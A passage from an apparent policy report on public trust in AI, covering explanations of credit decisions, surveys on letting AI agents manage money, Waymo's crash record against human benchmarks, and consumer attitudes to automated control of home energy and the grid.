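- It failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

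The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants. Another showed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. A third combined these factors with the sources and averages, and the fullest added the algorithm's exact rule.

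| Explanation | Correct overall | Spotted false data | Spotted reliance on one factor | Spotted missing factors | Confident they could challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available data | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors used | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Factors, sources and averages | 78% | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, with the exact rule | 75% | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

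People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident and less accurate. Of those who saw only the available data, 94% accepted the correct refusal, so they weren't simply challenging everything.

Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information can make an error harder to notice, or lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule makes sense. The second possibility fits the results better. The share of participants who noticed that the algorithm relied on one factor fell from 71% to 59% when the explanation included the exact rule, even though the rule showed what the algorithm was doing. False data were easy to spot with any explanation because participants could check them against the applicant's details.

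Accuracy in this study was partly a matter of judgement. Participants could verify the false data, but they had to decide for themselves whether a high income should outweigh a history of unpaid debts. Belton and colleagues counted a refusal as wrong if it didn't match their own simplified prediction of who would miss a payment, and some participants may have thought a strict rule was reasonable. Still, a lender that asked customers only whether they liked the fullest explanation would have been misled. The fullest explanation raised the share of participants who thought they had enough information from 62% to 78%, but made participants worse at noticing when the algorithm was wrong.

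### Letting AI move the money

AI agents can now make payments and trades as well as recommend them. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, describes two American investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, that let customers connect their own agents to trade for them. Robinhood customers can also let an agent spend on a credit card.

The FCA's survey tested how much independence the British public would give AI in handling their money. Yonder randomly assigned each person one of five financial tasks and described three versions of an AI tool for it. The first only made recommendations. The second could act, but asked permission each time. The third acted by itself within rules the customer set. The table shows the share of people who said they would definitely or probably use each version.

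| Task | Recommends | Acts with permission | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| All tasks | 36% | 30% | 20% |

The task mattered about as much as the AI's independence. People were as willing to let an AI renew or switch their insurance by itself as to let one monitor their bank accounts and offer suggestions. Insurance is tedious to compare, and respondents expected AI to save them time and money on it. An AI that monitors bank accounts can see what a person buys, and misuse of personal or financial data was the most common worry in the survey, shared by 68% of respondents.

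Each person saw the three versions in order, which may have exaggerated the decline. Someone who had just said she would probably use the first version might have answered "no" to the third partly to show she had noticed the difference.

Only 4% of people surveyed said they would definitely use the most independent version of an AI that makes financial decisions for them, while 16% said they probably would and 41% said they definitely wouldn't. Mills reads these results generously, emphasising that one in five people are already open to AI making such decisions. When the survey asked more generally about giving an AI real-time access to banking and financial data, just 13% said yes.

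People also seem to want different things from an AI once it can act alone. Saving time was the benefit most closely linked to willingness to use the first two versions, but it ranked seventh of eight for the third, independent version. Feeling less stressed about money ranked first for that version, followed by fewer mistakes and less risk of fraud. Yet the share of people who expected the independent version to increase the chance of a mistake was 13 percentage points larger than the share who expected it to reduce the chance. For the version that only made recommendations, the share who expected a lower chance of mistakes was larger by 20 points.

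People use AI for their finances much more cautiously than talk of agents suggests. About one in six people who managed their finances used AI to help, mostly to summarise information or suggest what to do. Among those who used AI when choosing a financial product, between 62% and 80% compared its advice with other sources, depending on the product, and only 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion. This reliance is limited, since a person who checks an AI's answer against her bank's website trusts the bank at least as much as the AI.

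### Refunds instead of trust

In the FCA's survey, the most popular answer to what would make people more likely to use AI for their finances was clear rules to protect them if something went wrong (32%), followed by a proven record of accuracy (30%). Only 13% chose an offer from a provider they already trusted, even though people could pick up to three answers. People may not act on these answers, but the preference for protection makes sense because customers can understand a promise to repay them even though they can't inspect an algorithm.

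British rules on scams show how a promise to refund customers can work. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund many victims tricked into sending money to criminals. In the first ten months, victims got back 88% of the money lost to scams that the rules covered, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. Firms closed 83% of claims within five business days. A customer with this protection has less reason to worry about how well her bank's AI detects scams, though she still has to trust the bank to pay. The bank can measure how well its system works, and it now loses money when the system fails.

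Refunds can also make the system worse for customers by giving the bank a reason to block genuine payments. Suppose a missed scam costs the bank £500, and blocking a genuine payment costs it £2 in staff time. The bank would save money as long as it blocked fewer than 250 genuine payments for each scam it stopped. The customers whose payments were blocked would face embarrassment and delay, usually without compensation.

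Other protections are limited. Deposit insurance repays savers, up to a limit, if their bank fails, but not if an AI moves their savings into a bad investment. A right to complain helps when a customer can show what went wrong and what it cost her, as she often can with a mistaken fee. It helps less with investment advice, because even sensible advice can lose money, and less still with a refusal of credit, because she would have to show what would have happened if she had received the loan. A refund also can't make leaked financial data private again.

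These protections don't clearly cover payments by AI agents. Payment firms are generally liable for payments that a customer didn't authorise, but a customer who tells an agent to buy a cheap flight has authorised a purchase, even if the agent buys the wrong flight. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear whether the customer, the AI developer, the payment firm or the merchant would be liable. Mills suggests that a bank might be responsible for an agent in its own app, while a customer who uses her own agent might be responsible for where it takes her business. Britain's competition authority has confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, but that doesn't settle who pays in each case.

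Limits on what an agent may do could partly replace both trust and compensation. For example, someone who caps an agent's spending at £50 a month needs to trust it only with that amount. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, summarises the Mills review as saying that customers must be able to limit and withdraw the authority they give agents.

Protection can replace trust only when people have it, and many are wrong about when they do. The FCA's survey asked what people could do if they took investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT and it went wrong. They would have no formal route to put things right, and 40% of people knew this. Those who already used AI for their finances were no better informed, at 39%, but they were less likely to say they didn't know. Of this group, 41% wrongly believed that they could take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles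 disputes with financial firms, or that the provider had to consider their complaint fairly, compared with 21% of the public as a whole. Some of the people most willing to follow a chatbot's investment advice may therefore be relying on protection they don't have.

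## Does a good safety record win trust in self-driving cars?

Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, yet about seven in ten Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Public confidence hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, when Waymo built most of its safety record. Passengers have more reason than bank customers to care how well the system works, because a bank can refund a stolen payment, while a crash can cause permanent injury. People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea, though many were probably comfortable before their first ride.

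### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in a growing number of American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

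| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures include crashes that somebody else caused and injuries to people outside the Waymo. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer than the benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% rarer.

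Waymo's advantage is much smaller in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, against an expected 169, compared with 15 against an expected 404 for crashes between vehicles crossing paths at intersections. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, perhaps because even a carefully driven car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers. In one of them, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a separate study of driverless crashes, notes that they too found the largest reduction at intersections. An earlier paper from the same team, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. That estimate has barely changed while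 the distance has grown nearly fortyfold, which suggests that the early result was not just luck.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo must report even minor scrapes to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while human drivers often don't report theirs. Counting every crash would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is, so the company focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

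NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human crash rate by counting every 68 crashes in police records as 100. This correction favours Waymo, but without it, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate of about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. The airbag comparison uses no correction.

Location matters more. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the crowded centre and 2 in the suburbs. They drive a fifth of their miles in the centre, so their average is 2.8. A taxi service that drives four-fifths of its miles there should be compared with 5.2, the average for human drivers on the same mix of streets. If the service had 4 crashes per million miles, it would look more dangerous than human drivers against the 2.8 average, even though its rate is below the 5.2 benchmark. Waymo makes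 this kind of adjustment and publishes the mileage and crash counts for small areas so that other researchers can repeat it.

Waymo still can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow, so the record is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on a freeway on a winter evening.

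### Objections to the record

The most obvious objection is that Waymo's own researchers did the work and chose the outcomes and the method, and the company benefits if the public believes the results. In July 2026, however, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit funded by insurers, published its own study. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

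The institute's injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's, but the data were limited. After removing duplicates and crashes too minor for a human driver to report, the researchers had only 64 Waymo crashes in autonomous mode. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. The institute had to use Waymo's own mileage figures because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. It could study only Waymo because no competitor publishes its mileage.

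*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. If Waymo had only exaggerated its mileage, every type of crash would look rarer by the same proportion, and the mix would still resemble the human one. But intersection crashes make up a smaller share than they do for human drivers, as one would expect from Kusano and colleagues' results. This method can't show how often the cars crash, but it makes it unlikely that exaggerated mileage alone explains those results.

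Critics can also object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver, because the average includes drunk drivers, people reading their phones and people in old cars. Waymo replies that these drivers are part of the traffic its cars join, and that nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk. That answer is better suited to a city deciding whether to allow the taxis than to a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one instead of driving. Even if removing the worst drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's would still be about 64% below it. Newer cars don't explain much of the gap. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that Waymo describes, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

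Driverless taxis could also add traffic, so their effect on total crashes depends on how many of their miles replace human driving. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so it reduces the total number of injury crashes if more than 18% of its miles replace human-driven ones, and increases it if less than 18% do. Waymo's claim that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased rests on the wrong calculation. A small study by the data company YipitData (2026) found that Uber trips fell by nearly the same proportion among people who took up Waymo (13.8%) as among those who didn't (13.2%). Many Waymo trips evidently don't replace an Uber trip, though they may replace a drive in the passenger's own car.

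### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Some arithmetic shows why. If cars are involved in deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

chance of no deaths = e^(−rn)

where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, then, a rate above 3/*n* is hard to believe, because a record that clean would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

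The overall US rate in 2013, often used as the human benchmark, was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 3/*n* to be that low, *n* has to be about 275 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short even if none of its cars had ever been in a fatal crash. Average drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance, so having none could still be luck.

Waymo's record is probably not that clean. Its published figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death through June 2026, compared with an expected 58, but don't show how many of the 3 were fatal. The table gives the results for each possible number of fatal crashes, assuming one death in each.

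| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to get this down to 1.09, with no further deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 711 million |

If all three were fatal, Waymo's rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, no better than the national one. This comparison is too harsh on Waymo because it counts a death in a collision with a human driver against Waymo's miles alone, while the national statistics count a death in a two-car collision against the miles of both cars. If the average fatal crash involved 1.5 vehicles, a fair benchmark would be about 1.6, and the 275 million miles would fall to about 183 million.

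The crash count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. Such a crash counts as one involving a Waymo, even though another car hit the man first. Counting this way is fair as long as the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong, as Waymo's does.

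A very safe car can easily fail a test based on deaths. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below 1.09 per 100 million miles, its cars would still have about a 45% chance of being in at least one fatal crash within 275 million miles. Serious injuries are a better guide because they are more common. Luck can't plausibly explain 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo leaves out cases for which it couldn't get a police report, but even if these doubled the count to 6, the reduction would still be about 90%.

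All these calculations treat Waymo as a single driver, but the company keeps changing its software and hardware, so miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the next one.

### School buses and construction zones

Crash rates can miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. The company reported no collisions. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the new software (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several drove past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in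 construction zones*).

These faults don't contradict the crash record, which would include any injuries they had caused. They matter because every car runs similar software, so a program that misreads school buses can repeat the mistake across a whole fleet, while a human driver who ignores one is a single bad driver. A correction, if it works, can also reach the whole fleet at once. A parent could accept that Waymo has fewer crashes than human drivers and still doubt the company's assurance that it has fixed a particular problem, which in Mayer and colleagues' terms would mean trusting its general ability more than its word.

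### Ten years of fear

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has repeatedly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The first figure comes from Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016), published when hardly anyone could have ridden in such a car. Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* reports that the rise in 2018 followed several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal. The larger rise in 2023, reported in Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, is harder to explain.

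Some people may have had Tesla in mind. Its Autopilot, which featured in news about crashes, helps a driver who is supposed to stay alert. In an AAA survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Someone who believes this could easily blame self-driving cars for the failures of driver-assistance systems.

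Most of the AAA series also predates Waymo's record, so it can't show much about whether the record wins trust. The years since 2024 are a better test. KQAK's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars* reports that the share of drivers who said they would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13% between AAA's 2024 and 2025 surveys. But an index of confidence from the research firm JD Power, which runs from 0 to 100, was 39 in both 2024 and April 2026. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that the share of vehicle owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58% over the same two years, but that doesn't show whether they knew how often self-driving cars crash.

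AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars over that period, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. The survey covered only drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation. If these were mainly enthusiasts early on, some of the decline could come from more ordinary drivers joining the group, but that wouldn't explain why comfort with trains and subways rose. Drivers also came to prefer technology that assists them while they stay in charge.

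In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans expected to feel uneasy on a driverless ride, 16% expected to feel somewhat comfortable, and 7% expected to feel extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala) describes a larger survey with similar results at about the same time. In that survey, 25% of 8,567 adults felt comfortable with the idea of riding alone in a driverless car.

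Many people also expect the cars to be dangerous. In one round of YouGov's *Driverless Cars* poll of Americans, 25% said they would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 80% in a car with a human driver. In the same round, 42% thought that widespread use of driverless cars would increase deaths and injuries on the roads, compared with 34% in another round. These people may be wrong about Waymo, but YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and hardly any other company has published a safety record.

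Opinion is at least as wary in Britain, where Waymo has been preparing to carry passengers. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons were the most uncomfortable about riding in a self-driving car of all the nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. Britons' greatest fear was job losses, which crash statistics cannot ease.

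Most Londoners would be uncomfortable in a self-driving car too, yet they tend to think that such cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones (YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*). Most would be comfortable on a self-driving train, however, especially with a member of staff on board (YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*). Familiarity may have helped, since Londoners have used driverless trains on the Docklands Light Railway since 1987. Trains are also easier to trust because they run on rails, away from cyclists and other people's driving.

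### Riders, neighbours and everyone else

Only 5% of the people in Pew's survey had ridden in a driverless car. Of those, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of people who had never tried it. This difference could come entirely from who chooses to ride, rather than from any effect of riding on trust. Comfortable riders were about 2% of all adults (40% of 5%), while 7% of all adults were comfortable, so the comfortable riders could all have felt that way before their first ride.

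Riders aren't typical. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or a two-year degree, and that men were more than twice as likely as women to have done so. People who took up Waymo also had less to get used to, because they already used ride-hailing often. YipitData found that they had averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips in the first half of 2025, compared with 12.9 for Uber customers in the same markets who never rode in a Waymo.

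Even if riding caused the whole difference, its effect on national opinion would be small for now. A 35-point increase among 5% of the population adds less than 2 points to the national figure. And most riders in Pew's survey did not say they were "very comfortable".

Living where driverless cars operate doesn't seem to be enough to win trust either. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May. In the past year, 5% had used a driverless taxi and 28% had used a service like Uber. Only 9% rated driverless taxis safe or very safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any kind of transport in the survey. Private cars got 27%, the bus 19% and Uber or Lyft 12%, though Uber and Lyft's lead over driverless taxis was small enough to be chance. Yet Waymo counted no crashes with serious injury or death in over 67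 million miles in Los Angeles, while human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance. Residents who feel unsafe in a Waymo may be worried about other drivers.

The same residents gave Waymo one of its better ratings for safety from harassment or crime. Among women, 21% considered a driverless taxi safe in this respect, compared with 13% for a taxi with a driver, while men saw little difference. A woman might therefore choose a Waymo late at night because she fears an unknown driver more than the software. The company would record her trip like any other, but the trip would be poor evidence that she trusts the car to drive well.

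In 2026 more Americans came to consider using Waymo even as their impression of the brand got worse, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*. Price and convenience probably matter a good deal to whether people would use a driverless taxi. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a driver at the same price and convenience, 85% chose the one with a driver, and 59% said they wouldn't feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances.

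To measure how riding in a self-driving car affects trust, researchers would have to offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone some weeks later. Surveying riders before and after their first trip gives weaker evidence, because news about the cars can change opinion in the meantime. AAA's 2016 finding that drivers trusted semi-autonomous features more after using them seems to rest on a comparison of people who owned cars with those features and people who didn't, which is weaker evidence still.

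### How safe is safe enough?

Many people want a self-driving car to be much safer than a human driver. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) found that people tolerate less risk from self-driving cars than from human-driven ones. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) attributes such demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. Fortune (2018) reported an AAA survey in which 73% of US drivers considered themselves better than average.

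Nearly all the drivers who think they are safer than average could be right. Suppose 100 drivers each drive the same distance. Ninety of them have 1 crash per million miles, and ten reckless ones have 21. The average is 3, so 90% of the drivers are better than average. A robotaxi as safe as the average driver would triple the risk for those ninety, who would be sensible to refuse it. A robotaxi with 82% fewer crashes than average would have 0.54 per million miles, about half the rate of the careful drivers. Some of the reckless ten presumably think they are among the careful ninety, and they would gain the most from switching to the robotaxi.

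Doubt about the figures is another reason to ask for a wide margin. A passenger who suspects that a company's statistics overstate its safety may want to see a published reduction of 80% before she believes in a real one of 40%. Giving up control is a further reason. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 74% wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, although a tired passenger who did so might well make matters worse. People require more safety when they also put others at risk. In JD Power's survey, 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food but only 31% to transport children. People also tend to blame machines more harshly than humans for the same mistake.

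Pedestrians and cyclists also rely on self-driving cars, and unlike passengers, they can't opt out. Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents felt comfortable walking or cycling near one. But about a quarter said they would be more willing to cross the road in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, because they trusted its programming to stop. That could be overtrust, since even a car with perfect software needs some distance to brake.

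Waymo cites a study from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which modelled the early introduction of self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers. In the model, this prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer cars. The benefit depends on people continuing to allow the cars on the road after they crash. Cars that prevented one crash in ten would still have the other nine, and the people they saved would seldom know.

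## What do people require of AI that runs energy systems?

People seem willing to let software adjust their heating or car charging if it saves them money and they can overrule it. They ask for human supervision of AI in the electricity grid, because they can't overrule it themselves. These conclusions are tentative, because researchers have rarely asked the public about AI in energy. Most of the evidence comes from older automation, such as remote-controlled thermostats and smart meters.

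### AI in the home and AI in the grid

Some energy AI works inside people's homes, where it can warm a house before prices rise or charge a car overnight. Customers can refuse a home system such as a smart thermostat. Other AI works out of sight, forecasting demand for grid operators or spotting power station equipment that is about to fail, and customers can't avoid it by choosing a different grid.

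The most direct evidence on AI in both homes and the grid comes from *Understanding consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector* (2024), commissioned by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. In three two-hour workshops, 36 customers discussed 12 possible uses of AI. They liked a proposed system that turns down the heating and delays appliances when electricity is expensive, provided they could override it and opt out. One participant, whose son is autistic, put the heating on whenever the house was cold, regardless of the cost. Participants also accepted AI in the grid without expecting to be able to opt out, but they wanted people to check it.

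Ofgem calls these findings indicative only. A sample of 36 people can show what worries customers have, but not how common those worries are. The grid scenario also told participants that the AI was designed to make supply more reliable and efficient, so their approval was partly of the promised benefits.

In a larger American survey, 61% of 1,530 people believed AI would be valuable for their household's electricity use (Utility Dive, 2024). The survey measured perceived usefulness rather than trust.

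### Letting the supplier turn down the heating

Grid operators have to match supply and demand at every moment, and wind and solar power make supply harder to adjust. Behavioural Insights Team (2025) expects Britain to depend increasingly on households that can shift when they use electricity. Some schemes leave the switching to customers, including one described by MCS Foundation (2025) that rewarded British households for using less during windows of an hour or two.

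With direct load control, the electricity supplier remotely turns devices such as heaters or air conditioners off and on when demand is high. If 100,000 homes each use one kilowatt less, demand on the grid falls by 100 megawatts. Direct load control doesn't require AI, but people would give up much the same control if an AI system ran their heating.

*Taking Charge* (Fell, 2016) reports an experiment with 2,002 British bill-payers. Participants imagined that their heating was electric, and each saw one of five tariffs. In four, the price varied between 10p and 30p a unit, either at fixed times or at times announced a day ahead, with or without a thermostat that could respond automatically. The fifth charged a flat 12p a unit but let the supplier switch the heating off and on for short periods. This would change the temperature by less than 1°C, and customers could override it.

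Direct load control was the only tariff that more people would accept (37%) than refuse (30%). For the other tariffs, 25% to 30% would sign up and 33% to 43% would not. People also expected direct load control to give them more control over their comfort and routines than the other tariffs would. Perhaps they mind a one-degree change in temperature less than having to plan dinner around a 30p peak price.

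The experiment can't show how much the override mattered, because everyone offered direct load control also got the temperature limit and the low price. The discount was probably too generous. Cutting the price from 14p to 12p would save about £107 on a heating bill of £752, then the average British gas bill, but Fell cites an estimate that switching off a heat pump at busy times may be worth only £10 to £15 a year. A supplier that could afford only the smaller sum might attract far fewer customers.

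In a later trial in real homes, heat pumps responded automatically to changing electricity prices. Fell found that homes could overheat when the pumps ran early to use cheap electricity, and that residents needed easy-to-use controls and a working override.

### Trading control for lower bills

Newton, John and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer perceptions of policies targeting consumer energy resources (CERs)*, surveyed 1,406 homeowners in Victoria, Australia, to test how much people still want control over car charging, heating and hot water when it costs money. Respondents could keep full control, set preferences for technology or a company to carry out, or let their electricity retailer decide the timing in return for a guaranteed result. They chose again after reading that full control would require more grid upgrades and raise bills.

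| Control over car charging | Before the explanation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | 44% | 20% |
| Partial control, with preferences set by the owner | 47% | 56% |
| Retailer controls the timing and guarantees the result | 9% | 25% |

People were most protective of their heating, and 61% initially wanted full control of it. The report puts this share at 24% after the explanation, but its own breakdown of who changed their minds gives 31%, the figure it prints for hot water. The report may have swapped the two results. Either way, the share who wanted full control of their heating fell by at least 30 percentage points.

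The wording probably exaggerated the change. Respondents read that bills would rise for everyone if most consumers wanted full control, but the second set of choices put "Biggest increase" beside full control, as though each household would pay for its own decision. If all customers share the cost of upgrades, one household's choice will hardly affect its bill. The survey also gave no amounts of money, so respondents couldn't judge whether control was worth the price. It is still good evidence that many people don't insist on operating every device themselves.

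### Doubts about the supplier's motives

An offer to save customers money may fail if they don't believe the company making it. Some older participants in Ofgem's workshops couldn't see why a profit-driven company that sells energy would help them use less of it. Their doubt is reasonable, but the supplier can also save money when customers shift their use away from busy times, because electricity usually costs it more then.

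In Fell's survey, 6% of people considered their supplier untrustworthy in providing a reliable supply, but 29% considered it untrustworthy in acting in their best interest. People who trusted their supplier to charge fairly, inform them clearly and act in their interest were more willing to accept direct load control. Trust in the reliability of supply had no clear link with acceptance, so in Mayer and colleagues' terms, integrity and benevolence mattered more than ability.

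The link between trust and acceptance was only a little over half as strong for tariffs in which the customer's own thermostat responded to prices. The study didn't test whether this difference was due to chance, but customers who set their own thermostats may have less need to trust the supplier. Trust, privacy concerns, age, income and other characteristics together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in willingness to accept direct load control.

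Stenner, Frederiks and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to participate in direct load control*, also found that customers offered a programme by an Australian energy company were less willing to register if they distrusted the company. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group a two-sentence message designed to restore trust, which modestly reduced the effect of distrust.

But two sentences can't make a company more trustworthy, and a company with bad intentions could send the same message. Customers would have better reason to trust the company if it published how often it had switched off customers' heating and how much those customers had saved.

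### The Dutch smart meters

The Dutch government's plan to require smart meters, which automatically send readings to energy companies, showed how people may respond when they can't refuse. Smart meters don't need AI, but frequent readings can reveal when people get up, go out or leave for a holiday.

In 2008, Cuijpers and Koops, legal researchers at Tilburg University, assessed the Dutch smart meter plan against the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer) blocked two smart meter bills in 2009. Privacy was one objection, but according to a Senate document, the expected energy saving of 2% was also uncertain, and a recent survey had found that the public didn't support the bill. The plan would therefore have forced households to give up some privacy for an uncertain energy saving.

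van Elburg describes how opposition from consumer and privacy groups pushed the government towards a voluntary scheme. The Senate passed a revised law in February 2011. Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!* explains that households could now refuse a meter without committing an offence. Companies could no longer read meters continuously, but only for purposes such as billing, house moves and technical management. Someone who moved into a home with a smart meter could ask the company to stop reading it remotely.

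By the end of 2016, nearly 3 million Dutch households had a smart meter. This shows that a voluntary scheme could spread widely, but it is weak evidence of trust, because people who did nothing could still end up with a meter. The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman had argued that the law should require people to opt in. Under his proposal, the number of meters would have been a better measure of what households wanted.

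Privacy is still a concern with newer devices. Contracting Business' *Copeland Study Links Smart Thermostat Adoption With Rising Privacy Concerns* reports a 2026 survey of American homeowners by Copeland, which has a smart-home business. In the survey, 55% had little or no understanding of how manufacturers use smart thermostat data. Concern about surveillance had risen only slightly since 2022, from 16% to 19%, while adoption continued to grow.

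### Trusting a grid that nobody sees

An override can't reassure people about AI that balances supply for a whole country. *Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000) suggests that they may rely instead on trust in the authorities managing it. Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 91 people to judge the risks and benefits of various hazards and to say how much they trusted the authorities managing them. When people knew little about a hazard, those with more trust in the authorities saw lower risks and greater benefits, but trust made no clear difference when they knew the hazard well.

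The study was small, didn't concern AI, and can't rule out that people distrust the authorities because they already consider a hazard dangerous. But its account fits Ofgem's workshops, where participants knew little about how grids work and largely trusted the industry to use AI in them. One participant trusted energy companies as much as any big company because they were regulated. Another said of AI in the grid, "If this all works then it's great. If it doesn't? Then it's catastrophic."

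If Siegrist and Cvetkovich are right, a grid operator may gain more trust by dealing honestly with power cuts than by explaining its forecasting software. Public trust would then be a poor check on the software, because an operator with a good reputation could install a bad system and customers might not notice until the power failed.

Workshop participants had no clear view on whether AI would make power cuts more or less likely than entirely manual operation. An operator could provide evidence by publishing the minutes of supply lost per customer before and after it introduced AI, adjusted for bad weather. But these figures might be of little use for judging the risk of very rare failures, which people fear most.

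Opposition to data centres is different from opposition to AI that runs energy systems. A resident may object to a data centre because it uses a lot of electricity or spoils her view, yet be happy for AI to help balance the grid. Someone else may welcome the jobs it brings but not want software controlling the power supply.

### What regulators have published, and whom they asked

Energy regulators have begun to set out how companies should use AI, though much of their advice isn't binding. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) updates guidance first published in May 2025. It describes good practice for making AI safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, while existing laws and licence conditions still apply.

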